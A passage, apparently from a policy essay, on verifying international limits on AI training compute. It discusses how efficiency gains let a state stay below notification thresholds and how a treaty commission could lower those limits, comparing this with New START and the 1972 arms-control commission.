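Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After two years, B could match the results of an old 10²⁶-operation run with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The hypothetical site would finish in 3.6 days, and B would not have to notify anyone.

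A commission could review the limit at each regular session, much as the New START commission set the number of missile-test recordings every year. The original agreement could set a range and let the commission lower the limit within it, so that each change wouldn't need ratification. The two governments would still have to agree on each step, and a government planning a run just under the old limit would have a good reason to delay. Agreement could also be slow. The talks on theatre missile defences took four years to produce texts that never took effect.

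Lowering the limit would also create more work for the delegates, because more sites would be large enough to break it and many would be harder to find. They would have less time to discuss each one. At some point a rule based on operations may stop being useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats limits on large training runs as a substitute for banning dangerous AI directly. It considers a direct ban unworkable for now because people understand the dangers poorly. Both countries could therefore obey the limit while building systems that the agreement was supposed to cover. The 1972 charter let either side raise changes in the strategic situation as well as suspected breaches, and the members of an AI commission would need to be able to raise changes in the technology.
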